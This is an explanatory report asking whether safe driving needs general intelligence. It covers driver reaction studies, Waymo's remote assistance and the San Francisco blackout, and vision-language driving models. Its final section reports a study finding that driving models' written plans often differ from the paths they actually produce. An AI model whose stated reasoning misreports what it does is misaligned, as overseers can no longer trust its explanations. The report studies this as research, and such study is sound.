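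Drivers can judge that they are about to hit something without knowing what it is. As an object gets closer, its image on the eye grows, which researchers call looming. A car 1.8 metres wide and 60 metres away fills an angle of 0.03 radians. If the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the angle is growing by 0.01 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives three seconds, the time until impact, so the driver doesn't need to know the distance or the speed. Wann's *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* reviews the research on looming and other visual cues that people steer by.

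Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a computer model of drivers that uses looming. In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough evidence to drop the current plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. The following car travels 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

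Real drivers are about as quick. In published experiments with a braking car ahead, average response times ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the cars explained 88% of the differences, so reaction time depends much more on urgency than on a fixed speed of thought. Nobody sets a goal and mentally compares plans in that time, at least not in the way Rasmussen meant.

### Expectation and surprise

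If drivers don't reason in a conflict, they must notice in some other way that the situation has changed. Johan Engström, a researcher at Waymo, and his colleagues think they notice through surprise. Drivers constantly form expectations about the road, such as that an oncoming car will stay in its lane, and they act when what they see no longer fits.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) shows how a computer can calculate surprise. The simplest measure of surprise at an event x is −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability the observer had given it. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the car in the next lane will cut in. With base-2 logarithms, the surprise is about 10 if it does and 0.0014 if it doesn't. One of the paper's own measures rises only when something that seemed unlikely becomes more likely, so it ignores evidence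 that confirms what the driver expected.

The researchers took the probabilities from a neural network that had learned to forecast traffic, and applied the measures to two events recorded by Waymo's cars. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of another, and in the other, a car stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn. They had picked both events because they were surprising, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms. The measures could still help a car decide when to stop or ask for help. But they depend on where other road users are and where they were expected to be, so they would not flag an empty lane behind a line of cones.

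Schumann and colleagues' model combines surprise with planning. At each moment it does the following:

1. It estimates where the other vehicle is and how fast it is moving, from its apparent size and looming.
2. It imagines many paths the other vehicle could physically take, and favours the ones that obey traffic norms. Once the vehicle breaks a norm, the model stops assuming that it will go on behaving properly.
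3. It adds up the surprise for as long as its own plan looks bad. If the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one with the best expected outcome, counting collisions, harsh braking and leaving the lane as bad.

The model samples whatever is physically possible, so it can respond to behaviour that nobody listed in advance, without general intelligence. The researchers set its parameters by hand to match human drivers in two kinds of conflict. With the same settings, it also came close to human behaviour in a third kind, at an intersection.

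For each situation, the researchers told the model which norm mattered, such as keeping to a lane or yielding to traffic with the right of way, so this part did not carry over to new situations by itself. They say a version with general norms is feasible, but they didn't build one. People bring many such expectations to every road, and deciding which apply is a good part of what others call common sense.

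The same limitation appears in an earlier model of careful driving. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) simulates a driver approaching a parked bus that may be hiding a pedestrian. The simulated driver slows down, then speeds up once the view is clear, although it has no explicit rule for doing so. Similar caution might have spared the child in Santa Monica. But the model's designers had built in the assumptions that a pedestrian might be there and that any pedestrian would step out, whereas a parent driving past a school at half past eight already knows that a child might do so.

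### Facing a surprise for the first time

Drivers in experiments soon learn to expect trouble, so the most useful studies surprise each person only once. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, where each met one oncoming car that suddenly steered towards their lane. The time to collision was the same for everyone, but the car's path varied.

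Twenty-one drivers met a car that cut across their path at a steep angle. Most of them could steer behind it, and 19 avoided a crash. Another 21 met a car that came only partly into their lane. They could pass it on the shoulder side, and 20 avoided a crash. The remaining 22 met a car that headed straight at them at a shallow angle and left no obvious way out, and 19 of them crashed.

These people typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of the other car's swerve to brake or steer, which is too long to be a reflex and far longer than the 1.5 seconds that older rules of thumb allow for a surprise. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the pattern as stimulus, wait, response. Waiting can be sensible, because the other driver may correct the mistake, and swerving too soon could put both cars on the same side of the road.

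Schumann and colleagues ran their model through the same three situations, and in the hardest it crashed 82% of the time, compared with 86% for the people. When they let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed 52% of the time. Faster thinking would therefore help, which is encouraging for computers, but the model still crashed about half the time because it couldn't predict what the other car would do. More intelligence doesn't remove that uncertainty. Braking early would at least soften the impact, and a car that is never slow to brake has an advantage there.

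In a study in Guelph, Canada, 52 participants each had a car turn into their path at an intersection three times. Response times and collisions changed so much with repetition that Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first encounter. People learn a great deal from one close call, but on real roads most people meet any particular emergency at most once.

This research calls for some caution because several of the researchers work for Waymo, which compares its cars with models of human drivers and so benefits if people turn out to be slow. However, the Leeds experiment was a joint project with the university's own researchers, and its main result, that people escape when they can see a way out, does little to make self-driving cars look better. Drivers in a simulator are also in no danger, and they may brake differently when their lives are at risk.

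### Twenty hours, and sixteen years

The 20 or so hours a teenager takes to learn to drive are only the last step in a much longer period of learning. LeCun uses this example to show what machines lack, but by the age of 16 a person has been awake for something like 75,000 hours. They have spent that time walking, running, catching things, crossing roads and watching other people, and many have sat in the passenger seat for hundreds of hours. Driving lessons teach them to use the pedals and mirrors and to apply the traffic rules to a world they already know.

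As LeCun argues, a system that has only seen roads lacks that knowledge. Latapie (2025), in *Common Sense Is All You Need*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that Level 5 is unattainable without common sense, and wants AI systems that start from minimal prior knowledge and learn from the situation they are in. Teenagers learning to drive start with much more prior knowledge than that. Latapie also credits all animals with common sense, but drivers run over many cats, so staying safe in traffic must also take some knowledge of traffic.

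The teenager is still not a safe driver after 20 hours. When Mayhew, Simpson and Pak tracked newly licensed drivers in Nova Scotia month by month, the crash rate fell by about 40% over roughly the first seven months, then kept falling more slowly. In those seven months the drivers learned particular things, such as how long a gap has to be and where cars tend to pull out, but they did not become much more intelligent. Part of the fall may have other causes, because the figures count crashes per driver rather than per mile, and new drivers may change when and where they drive. Still, the fall is steep enough to show that drivers with general intelligence and basic training have many avoidable crashes.

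Hazard-perception tests measure part of what new drivers lack. The candidate watches films shot from a driver's seat and responds as soon as a situation looks likely to become dangerous, for instance when a parked car's front wheels begin to turn. Experienced drivers usually respond sooner than new ones. Mark Horswill and his colleagues followed people who took the licensing test in Queensland, Australia, and found a modest link between failing and crashing. People who failed were about 25% more likely to crash over the next year, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. Short courses improve people's scores, which suggests that anticipating danger is largely a trained skill.

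Studies of intelligence and road injury give the sceptics some apparent support. One study followed the hospital records of more than a million Swedish men for about two decades after they took intelligence tests at conscription, at about age 18. Men who scored 15 IQ points lower had a rate of road injury about 25% higher. Among Australian servicemen of the Vietnam era, about 147 per 10,000 of those who scored 80 to 85 died in motor vehicle crashes, compared with about 52 per 10,000 of those who scored 100 to 115.

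These differences are large, but they probably don't measure how well people drive in unfamiliar situations. Men with lower scores were poorer on average, and may have driven older cars, driven more at night or drunk more. The Swedish men with lower scores also had more falls, burns and especially poisonings, which don't depend on driving skill. And the men in both groups all had general intelligence in the sense that matters for the dispute about self-driving cars. We can learn very little about a driver that has none by comparing people who have somewhat more or less of it.

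### Sudden conflicts and slow puzzles

Unfamiliar situations on the road come in two kinds, which differ in how much time the driver has. A sudden conflict leaves a few seconds at most, while a blocked street or a strange diversion allows the driver to stop and think.

| | Sudden conflict | Slow puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A child runs out from between parked cars | Roadworks block the only legal way out of a street |
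| What people use | Expectation and practised movements | Stored rules, other people's behaviour, and sometimes reasoning |
| How people fail | They react too late, or see no way out | They apply the wrong rule, or get impatient |
| What software is good at | Watching everywhere and braking at once | Waiting, provided that it recognises the need |

Driverless cars seem to have much more trouble with problems they have time to work out than with sudden dangers. Waymo's best results compared with human drivers are in collisions at intersections and with pedestrians, many of which happen suddenly, whereas its cars had time to respond to the school buses and the flooded road in San Antonio. The Cruise crash in San Francisco involved both kinds of problem. The first impact was sudden, but the car could have stayed where it was afterwards.

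The comparison isn't quite fair, because police records cover people's crashes but not their wrong turns at diversions. The traffic break on Interstate 280 is better evidence, since the other drivers there were in the same situation as the Waymo and stayed behind the patrol cars.

The time available to solve a puzzle also depends on how early the driver or car recognizes it. Signs for a freeway closure often begin a mile or more ahead, which at 65 miles per hour gives a driver who reads them nearly a minute. A car that responds only to the cones, from 300 yards away, has about nine seconds and may have traffic beside it, so the puzzle is now close to a sudden conflict. Part of Waymo's June repair made its cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, to try to recover some of that time.

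Even when drivers have time to puzzle over a situation, they don't always need general reasoning. Drivers faced with confusing roadworks mostly follow the car in front, wait to see what others do, or wind down the window and ask. Software could copy the first two. Brooks's escape from his blocked street is a harder case, because he had to see that no legal route was left, judge that a short drive the wrong way would be safe, and decide that breaking the traffic law was acceptable. That is knowledge-based behaviour in Rasmussen's full sense, and no stored rule would have produced it.

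Such cases are the strongest evidence that safe driving sometimes draws on general intelligence, but they are also the ones where a self-driving car can most easily get help from a person. A driver in a head-on conflict has no time to consult anybody, but an empty car at a blocked junction can stop and ask a remote operator what to do.

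## The San Francisco power cut and the staff who help the cars

Waymo's staff can help an empty car at a blocked junction only if one of them is free. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and the cars sent questions faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at the dark junctions until someone replied.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the normal exchange. The company gave more detail in February 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven operators. His office published their replies in one file, beginning with a letter from a driverless-truck company, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). At Waymo the exchange has five steps:

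1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. Staff do not watch the cars and wait for trouble. Waymo says a car may ask even when it could confidently go on, as an extra check.
2. Software passes the request to a free member of staff who has qualified to answer that kind of question. Some are as simple as whether the car is clean.
3. That person sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
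4. The person answers. A car that meets an odd line of cones may ask which lane they close. Staff can also tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street got guidance to use a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, so that a truck could pass.
5. The car checks the answer against what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

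While a car waits for staff to answer a request, it keeps monitoring the road, and Waymo says the software settles the vast majority of requests itself before anyone replies. A car that loses its connection should pull over, but one that has asked about a dark traffic signal waits until someone answers. If a car can't move at all, a roadside crew has to collect it.

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

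About 70 of the staff who help the cars were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet of 3,000 cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove over 4 million miles a week. About half of the staff worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff handled collisions, police and towing.

These figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. With seventy people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. Even if nobody took a break, that is less than two minutes of staff time per ride, so the staff cannot be secretly driving the cars. They could still be helping often, because at half a minute per answer they could answer a question every three miles.

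Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets American staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla told Markey in a letter dated 26 March that its staff in Austin and Palo Alto respond only when a car or a rider asks for help. They can change a car's path or nudge it a short distance, and as a last resort they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Even under that limit, a remote driver crashed into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla did not say how many such staff it has.

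The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with staff overseas, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. It also says that signals take about 250 milliseconds each way to the overseas centres, compared with 150 to the American ones. That extra tenth of a second would matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it matters much less to someone who needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer a question. Knowledge of American road rules is a better reason for concern. The senator's office says that in one of the school-bus cases the NTSB is still investigating, the Waymo relied on wrong information from a remote assistant.

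### 20 December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator this sequence in a filing on 30 January:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects some dark traffic signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
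| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service |
| Next day | The service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California law requires of human drivers. But the software sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Three days after the power cut, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog.

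Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. Several accounts misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) from the city's transport authority, SFCTA. The average was about two long stops per car.

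Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Crews had to collect the rest, 62 by Waymo's count and at least 63 by the transport authority's. Waymo says some of the long stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved one.

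At least three stopped Waymos got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. First responders moved two of the cars themselves.

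By the third dark signal in a row, a competent driver has worked out that the power is off across the district and no longer has to think through each one. Waymo's cars seem to have assessed each junction separately, since the company's fix tells them when they are in an area with a power cut. Together the cars had more information about the outage than any taxi driver in the city, but they weren't using it to decide whether to ask staff for help.

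Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. That is a fair criticism of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. But the software and the staffing can't be fully separated, because the software controlled when a car requested help and when it waited.

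### Why the staff could not keep up

The average number of busy staff equals the number of questions that arrive each minute multiplied by the minutes each answer takes. The illustrative example below uses fleet sizes close to the real ones, but its request rates are invented because Waymo does not disclose its own. It assumes each answer takes half a minute.

| | Cars | Each car asks | Questions a minute | Staff busy |
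|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 3,000 | once in two hours | 25 | about 12 |
| Blackout | 800 | every three minutes | 267 | about 133 |

On an ordinary evening, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van in Phoenix or cones in Los Angeles, so their requests rarely bunch together. The number of busy staff then typically varies by about the square root of its average, here three or four people, and 24 on duty would be enough more than 99% of the time. A larger fleet also needs fewer staff per car. With 12,000 cars, an average of 50 staff would be busy and about 70 on duty would be enough, so four times as many cars would need only about three times as many people.

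This saving disappears when a single cause makes many cars request help at the same time. In the example, about a quarter of the fleet needs more than ten times as many staff as the whole fleet needed an hour earlier. A larger fleet does not help, because twice as many cars in the blackout would send twice as many requests.

Suppose that 70 people are on duty and that cars elsewhere keep 10 of them busy. The other 60 can answer 120 questions a minute. If each car needs another answer after three minutes of driving, only 360 of the 800 cars can be moving at any time. The other 440 would be standing still, for nearly four minutes at each stop. The wait for a free person would be hundreds of times longer than the signal delay that worried Markey's office. This is consistent with what Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors in March, that the location of the staff had made no difference.

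The real queue may have been worse than this. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the car that has waited longest achieves nothing if another stopped car is in its way. Smith says badly managed queues can cause delays well beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

Keeping 133 people ready for a few evenings a year would be expensive. It is cheaper to run fewer cars when staff are busy, or to make the cars request help less often. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. Waymo also took cars off the road in December, but only by suspending its whole service. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can add staff to match it. However, normal demand is a poor guide to demand during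 a substation fire, and his colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many extra people the company had hired for surges.

### The repair, and the Fourth of July

Waymo's main fix was to let staff mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions they send about dark traffic signals. An internal alert also warns the company when such questions suddenly increase. Cooper added that Waymo had changed how its operations team responds to power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents.

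This is a sensible fix for another blackout because it removes the shared cause of the requests. It doesn't address other events that could confuse many cars at once, such as a flood, an earthquake or a large crowd. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments suggested the broader measure of feeding their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. Cooper said at the hearing that he couldn't commit to it.

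On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In a letter to the state's transport secretary, Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic and crowds even before the show began. By the end, some had stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets, trapping the city's shuttle buses. Several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

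KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that drivers were also stuck that night, past 1.30 a.m., so a crowd leaving in fog would have caused a jam without any Waymos. But a human driver can follow a steward's directions or squeeze on to the verge to let a bus through. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said of Waymos travelling in a line that "if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest turn into paperweights". Waymo answered that it had successfully supported the NBA All-Star Weekend and the FIFA World Cup. Those events also drew large crowds, so the July failure doesn't show that the cars fail at every big event.

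The July failure shows that the December repair was narrow. Many cars again got stuck at once for a shared reason, this time something other than a dark signal. The failure doesn't show that the repair broke down, because the reports describe gridlock and flat batteries, not a queue for remote help.

Adding staff does not help when a car fails to request help, as probably happened twice that same evening. A passenger filmed her Waymo driving over lit fireworks in the street and said it did not seem to slow down or react, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026). An empty Waymo caught fire after driving over a small firework on Connecticut Street, a company spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Underscore SF (2026).

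### Whether the help keeps the cars safe or only keeps them moving

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the companies had moved the person out of sight instead of removing them. He added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system. strangecosmos quotes him in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* and argues that Waymo's cars are therefore not fully autonomous.

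The newsletter Changing Lanes replies that remote help is ordinary support, like a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher when unsure. The comparison works when a driver can't tell whether a loading zone is free to use, but not at a junction where the traffic lights are out, because a taxi driver can cross one without a working radio.

In Smith's reading of the SAE levels, a car is at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits for help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it is arguably at Level 3, where the system drives but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Until it does, Waymo and Smith can disagree about whether the December stops were Level 4 or Level 3 behaviour.

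The label matters less to the dispute than who resolved the hardest cases. If staff did, Waymo's crash record is evidence that narrow software can drive safely with occasional human help, but not that it could do so alone. A sceptic can therefore accept the whole record and still maintain that safe driving takes common sense. Even so, the arrangement is a fairly good practical solution, because with one person for every 43 cars it uses very little general intelligence per mile.

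Waymo argues that its remote staff keep the cars moving but don't prevent crashes. It told Markey that the cars' requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, and that staff take seconds on average to answer them. That is too slow for a sudden conflict, so remote staff can hardly be responsible for Waymo's low crash rate at junctions.

The blackout is a rough test of this claim, because help suddenly became scarce. Cars that lacked an answer stopped, and Waymo says its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. So without prompt help, the software blocked streets but apparently did not drive recklessly. But blocking a street can also hurt people by delaying emergency services, and one ambulance waited 40 minutes. Some of the 7,000 crossings also came after a person had confirmed it was safe to go, so they don't show how well the software would have judged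 those junctions by itself.

Some questions plainly do concern safety, such as whether to enter a dark junction or which lane a line of cones closes.

Markey asked how often the cars request help and in what share of cases the answer changes what the car does. Those figures would settle most of this. All seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene. Waymo called the details trade secrets, though it said that requests per mile had fallen materially. It also argued that the number of requests means little, since the software resolves most of them unaided. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Waymo also withheld the share of cases in which the answer changes what the car does.

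Even with the second figure, we would still need to know what the car would have done without the answer, which Waymo could estimate by replaying the cases in simulation. As an illustration, suppose an answer changes the car's plan once every 10,000 miles, or 400 times a week at the February mileage. If the car would otherwise have sat still every time, the help is a convenience. But if one case in 100 would have ended in an injury crash, the staff are preventing four such crashes a week, while the published crash rate implies that fewer than three a week happen. Software alone would then have about two and a half times Waymo's actual injury crash rate, though still less than half the human rate.

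The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has said that he will introduce a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance. A rule that required only a count of requests would leave the question open, because it would count a check on whether a car is clean the same as a decision to enter a dark junction.

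## Vision-language models in the driving system

Besides relying on remote staff for common sense, developers are trying to build some into the car by adding a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and reason about it in words. A fleet's driving logs contain millions of red lights but very few burning cars, while the internet has plenty of pictures and descriptions of burning cars. Text can also provide reasons that video leaves out. Driving logs may show that other drivers didn't cut into a funeral procession, but a description of a funeral explains why.

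### Waymo's fast and slow networks

Waymo calls its main AI system the Waymo Foundation Model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, it works in four steps:

1. A fast network, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, together with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that carry detail the list leaves out.
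2. A slower VLM works from the camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then adapted it to its own driving data.
3. A third network, the World Decoder, takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and proposes paths for the car.
4. The separate validation layer checks each path before the car follows it.

Waymo has good reasons to want both the list and the embeddings. The embeddings can carry details such as the hand on the pole in Koopman's stop-sign example. But a validation layer can check whether a path goes through an object on the list, and it can't easily check a path against the strings of numbers in an embedding.

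The full-sized networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses distillation, in which it trains a large "teacher" network and then a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's output. For a scene with a burning car, the teacher might give a 60% weight to turning round, 35% to stopping and 5% to driving past. The student learns to match all three numbers, which contain more information than one correct answer would. But the student learns only from scenes on which Waymo runs the teacher. If none of them draws on what the teacher has learned about circus parades, for example, that knowledge may not reach the car.

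Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space would drive past. The VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn round. In its ten lessons, Waymo also gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, and describes the VLM's output as "hints" to the rest of the system. Waymo acknowledges that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack the spatial awareness to drive on their own.

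A VLM's slow response matters less for a burning car than for a child who runs into the road. At 25 mph, a car that spots a fire 200 metres away takes about 18 seconds to reach it, so a model that needs two or three seconds to respond is still useful. VLMs therefore suit the problems that driverless cars have time to work out, which are also the ones the cars seem to handle worst.

The driving software still weighs the VLM's hint against other considerations. In at least some of Waymo's freeway failures, the software gave another hazard priority over the cones, and it could override a VLM's warning in the same way. Neither of Waymo's posts gives figures for how often a hint changes what a car does or how often the hint is wrong. Waymo gives the burning car as an example of what the VLM can handle and does not report a case on the road.

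### From a chatbot on a simulated highway to networks that drive

The research behind these systems is only a few years old. In 2023, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a chatbot model, control of a car in a very simple highway simulator. The model could not see, so software tools supplied the positions of the other cars and checked whether a lane change was safe. Without any training in driving, it completed just over 60% of the runs. That was striking for a chatbot, but it still failed more than a third of the runs on an easy road.

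For the pickup truck carrying traffic cones, GPT-3.5 worked from descriptions that another model had written of two photographs. When all the cones were in the truck, GPT-3.5 advised the driver behind not to slow down. When some were also on the ground, it advised slowing down and keeping a distance. Fu and colleagues feared that a retrained car would get this distinction wrong. But two photographs are little evidence, and GPT-3.5 did not have to interpret the images itself.

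In 2024, researchers began using vision-language models to plan driving directly from images. DriveVLM wrote out its reasoning in steps before planning a path. Waymo's EMMA, built on Gemini, gave its results as text for several tasks, including planning a path and locating objects in three dimensions. But NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that writing a path as text, one position after another, is inefficient and ignores the physical limits on how a car can move.

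Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which extends a VLM to output driving actions. It works as follows:

- Its input is video from several cameras and a record of the car's own recent movement, with navigation instructions if available.
- It first writes a short explanation and then produces a path for about the next six seconds, with ten points per second. A separate decoder makes sure that a car could physically follow the path.
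- NVIDIA started from a VLM that had practised on 3.7 million questions about the physical world, of which 24,700 concerned driving videos. It then trained the model on explanations that link something visible to a decision. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and paths that matched them.

The training explanations took some care to prepare, because those in older datasets had two common faults. Some were vague, such as "the car should be cautious". Others cited events later in the clip, so they trained models to justify decisions with information the driver could not yet have had.

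NVIDIA compared the model with a version that output only a path. The model's planned paths were up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are relative improvements in the company's own tests. The model took 99 milliseconds per decision, during which a car at 25 mph moves about a metre. So at least one model that reasons in words is fast enough to steer, although speed doesn't address Waymo's objection about spatial awareness.

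*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two networks. The first takes the front camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and a route instruction. It describes the important road users and writes a driving instruction such as "make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction". The second turns that driving instruction and the image into a path. A Gemini model wrote the training sentences by describing in detail how cars moved in driving recordings, so nobody had to label them by hand.

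SteerVLA scored 90.71 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated driving scenarios. SimLingo, the best earlier system, scored 85.94. Splitting the work between two networks accounted for 2.87 points of the gain, and the richer sentences accounted for the other 1.90. On 11 kinds of scenario the researchers labeled long-tail, such as construction sites and accidents, the lead was about 8 points.

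The lead is larger on harder scenes, as we would expect if general knowledge were helping. But SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds per decision, and the simulator requires 20 decisions per simulated second, so one second of driving takes about 50 seconds of computing. On a real street at 25 mph, the car would travel 28 metres before each decision arrived. Gao and colleagues did not try to shorten the delay, but they expect standard techniques to do so. On recordings of real driving, a version of the system did about as well as existing methods.

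### Collecting rare scenes

Most public driving data is too ordinary to test how well a system handles rare situations. On the widely used nuScenes dataset, a program that ignores the cameras and continues the car's past movement can score well. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore released *WOD-E2E*, a set of 4,021 clips of rare situations from Waymo's logs. Automatic filters kept 0.1% of 6.4 million miles of driving, and people then discarded about 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original miles. Part of the search used Gemini to find unusual objects, so a general model helped select the clips before any driving network saw them.

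A share of 0.03% is about one mile in 3,300, so someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. An experienced driver has therefore seen many scenes like these, which include roadworks, debris, animals and cyclists losing control. They are a much better test of the less rare situations in the long tail than of events that happen once in 100 million miles.

Xu and colleagues also changed how to score a path. Trained raters scored three different paths for each clip on a scale from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a serious fault such as a late reaction and one for a minor fault such as needless braking. A model's path gets roughly the score of the rated path it most resembles. The usual method measures how far a path strays from the recorded driver's, which penalises a car for passing an obstacle on the other side when either side would do.

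Outside teams entered systems with and without language models:

| System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language model | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No language model | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No language model | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No language model, very small | 7.54 |

The best entry, Poutine, used a language model, but it led the best entry without one by only 0.2 points, and the other two language models did no better than their rivals. Poutine's developers also used the raters' score as the reward in training, so part of its lead may come from being optimized for the score used in the test. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models are better at learning from several datasets at once. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of entries that differ in many other ways.

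### When the words and the driving disagree

A car that explains itself would be easier to trust and repair, provided that it does what it says. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models do what they say in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, first published in March 2026 and later revised to cover newer models. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It covers road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each scene has video from six cameras and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right".

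The researchers compare a model's words with its path in four steps:

1. The model describes the situation and what it intends to do, and then outputs a path for the next five seconds.
2. The researchers extract four intended actions from the text, namely steering and acceleration for the first three seconds and for the last two. A small text model matches each one to the closest entry in a fixed list of actions.
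3. Simple rules classify what the path actually does in the same terms.
4. The measure is the share of the four actions that match.

They also score each path from 0 to 10. A path like the expert's gets 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, a safe path that ignores the instruction gets 4, leaving the road gets 1 and a crash gets 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points.

The researchers tested ten models, four built for driving, three for robotics and three for general use. They then had a simple mathematical model of a car carry out the stated actions instead of following the path each model had produced. The last column leaves out ties.

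| Model | All four actions match | Score of its own path | Score of its stated actions | Stated actions did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (driving) | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL (driving) | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 (driving) | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (robotics) | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (robotics) | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
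| Molmo2-ER (robotics) | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (general) | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (general) | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (general) | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

In half of the scenes, even the most consistent model failed to take at least one of the actions in its written plan. In the researchers' example, a model writes that it will slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of its lane is closed, but then drives straight on at the same speed.

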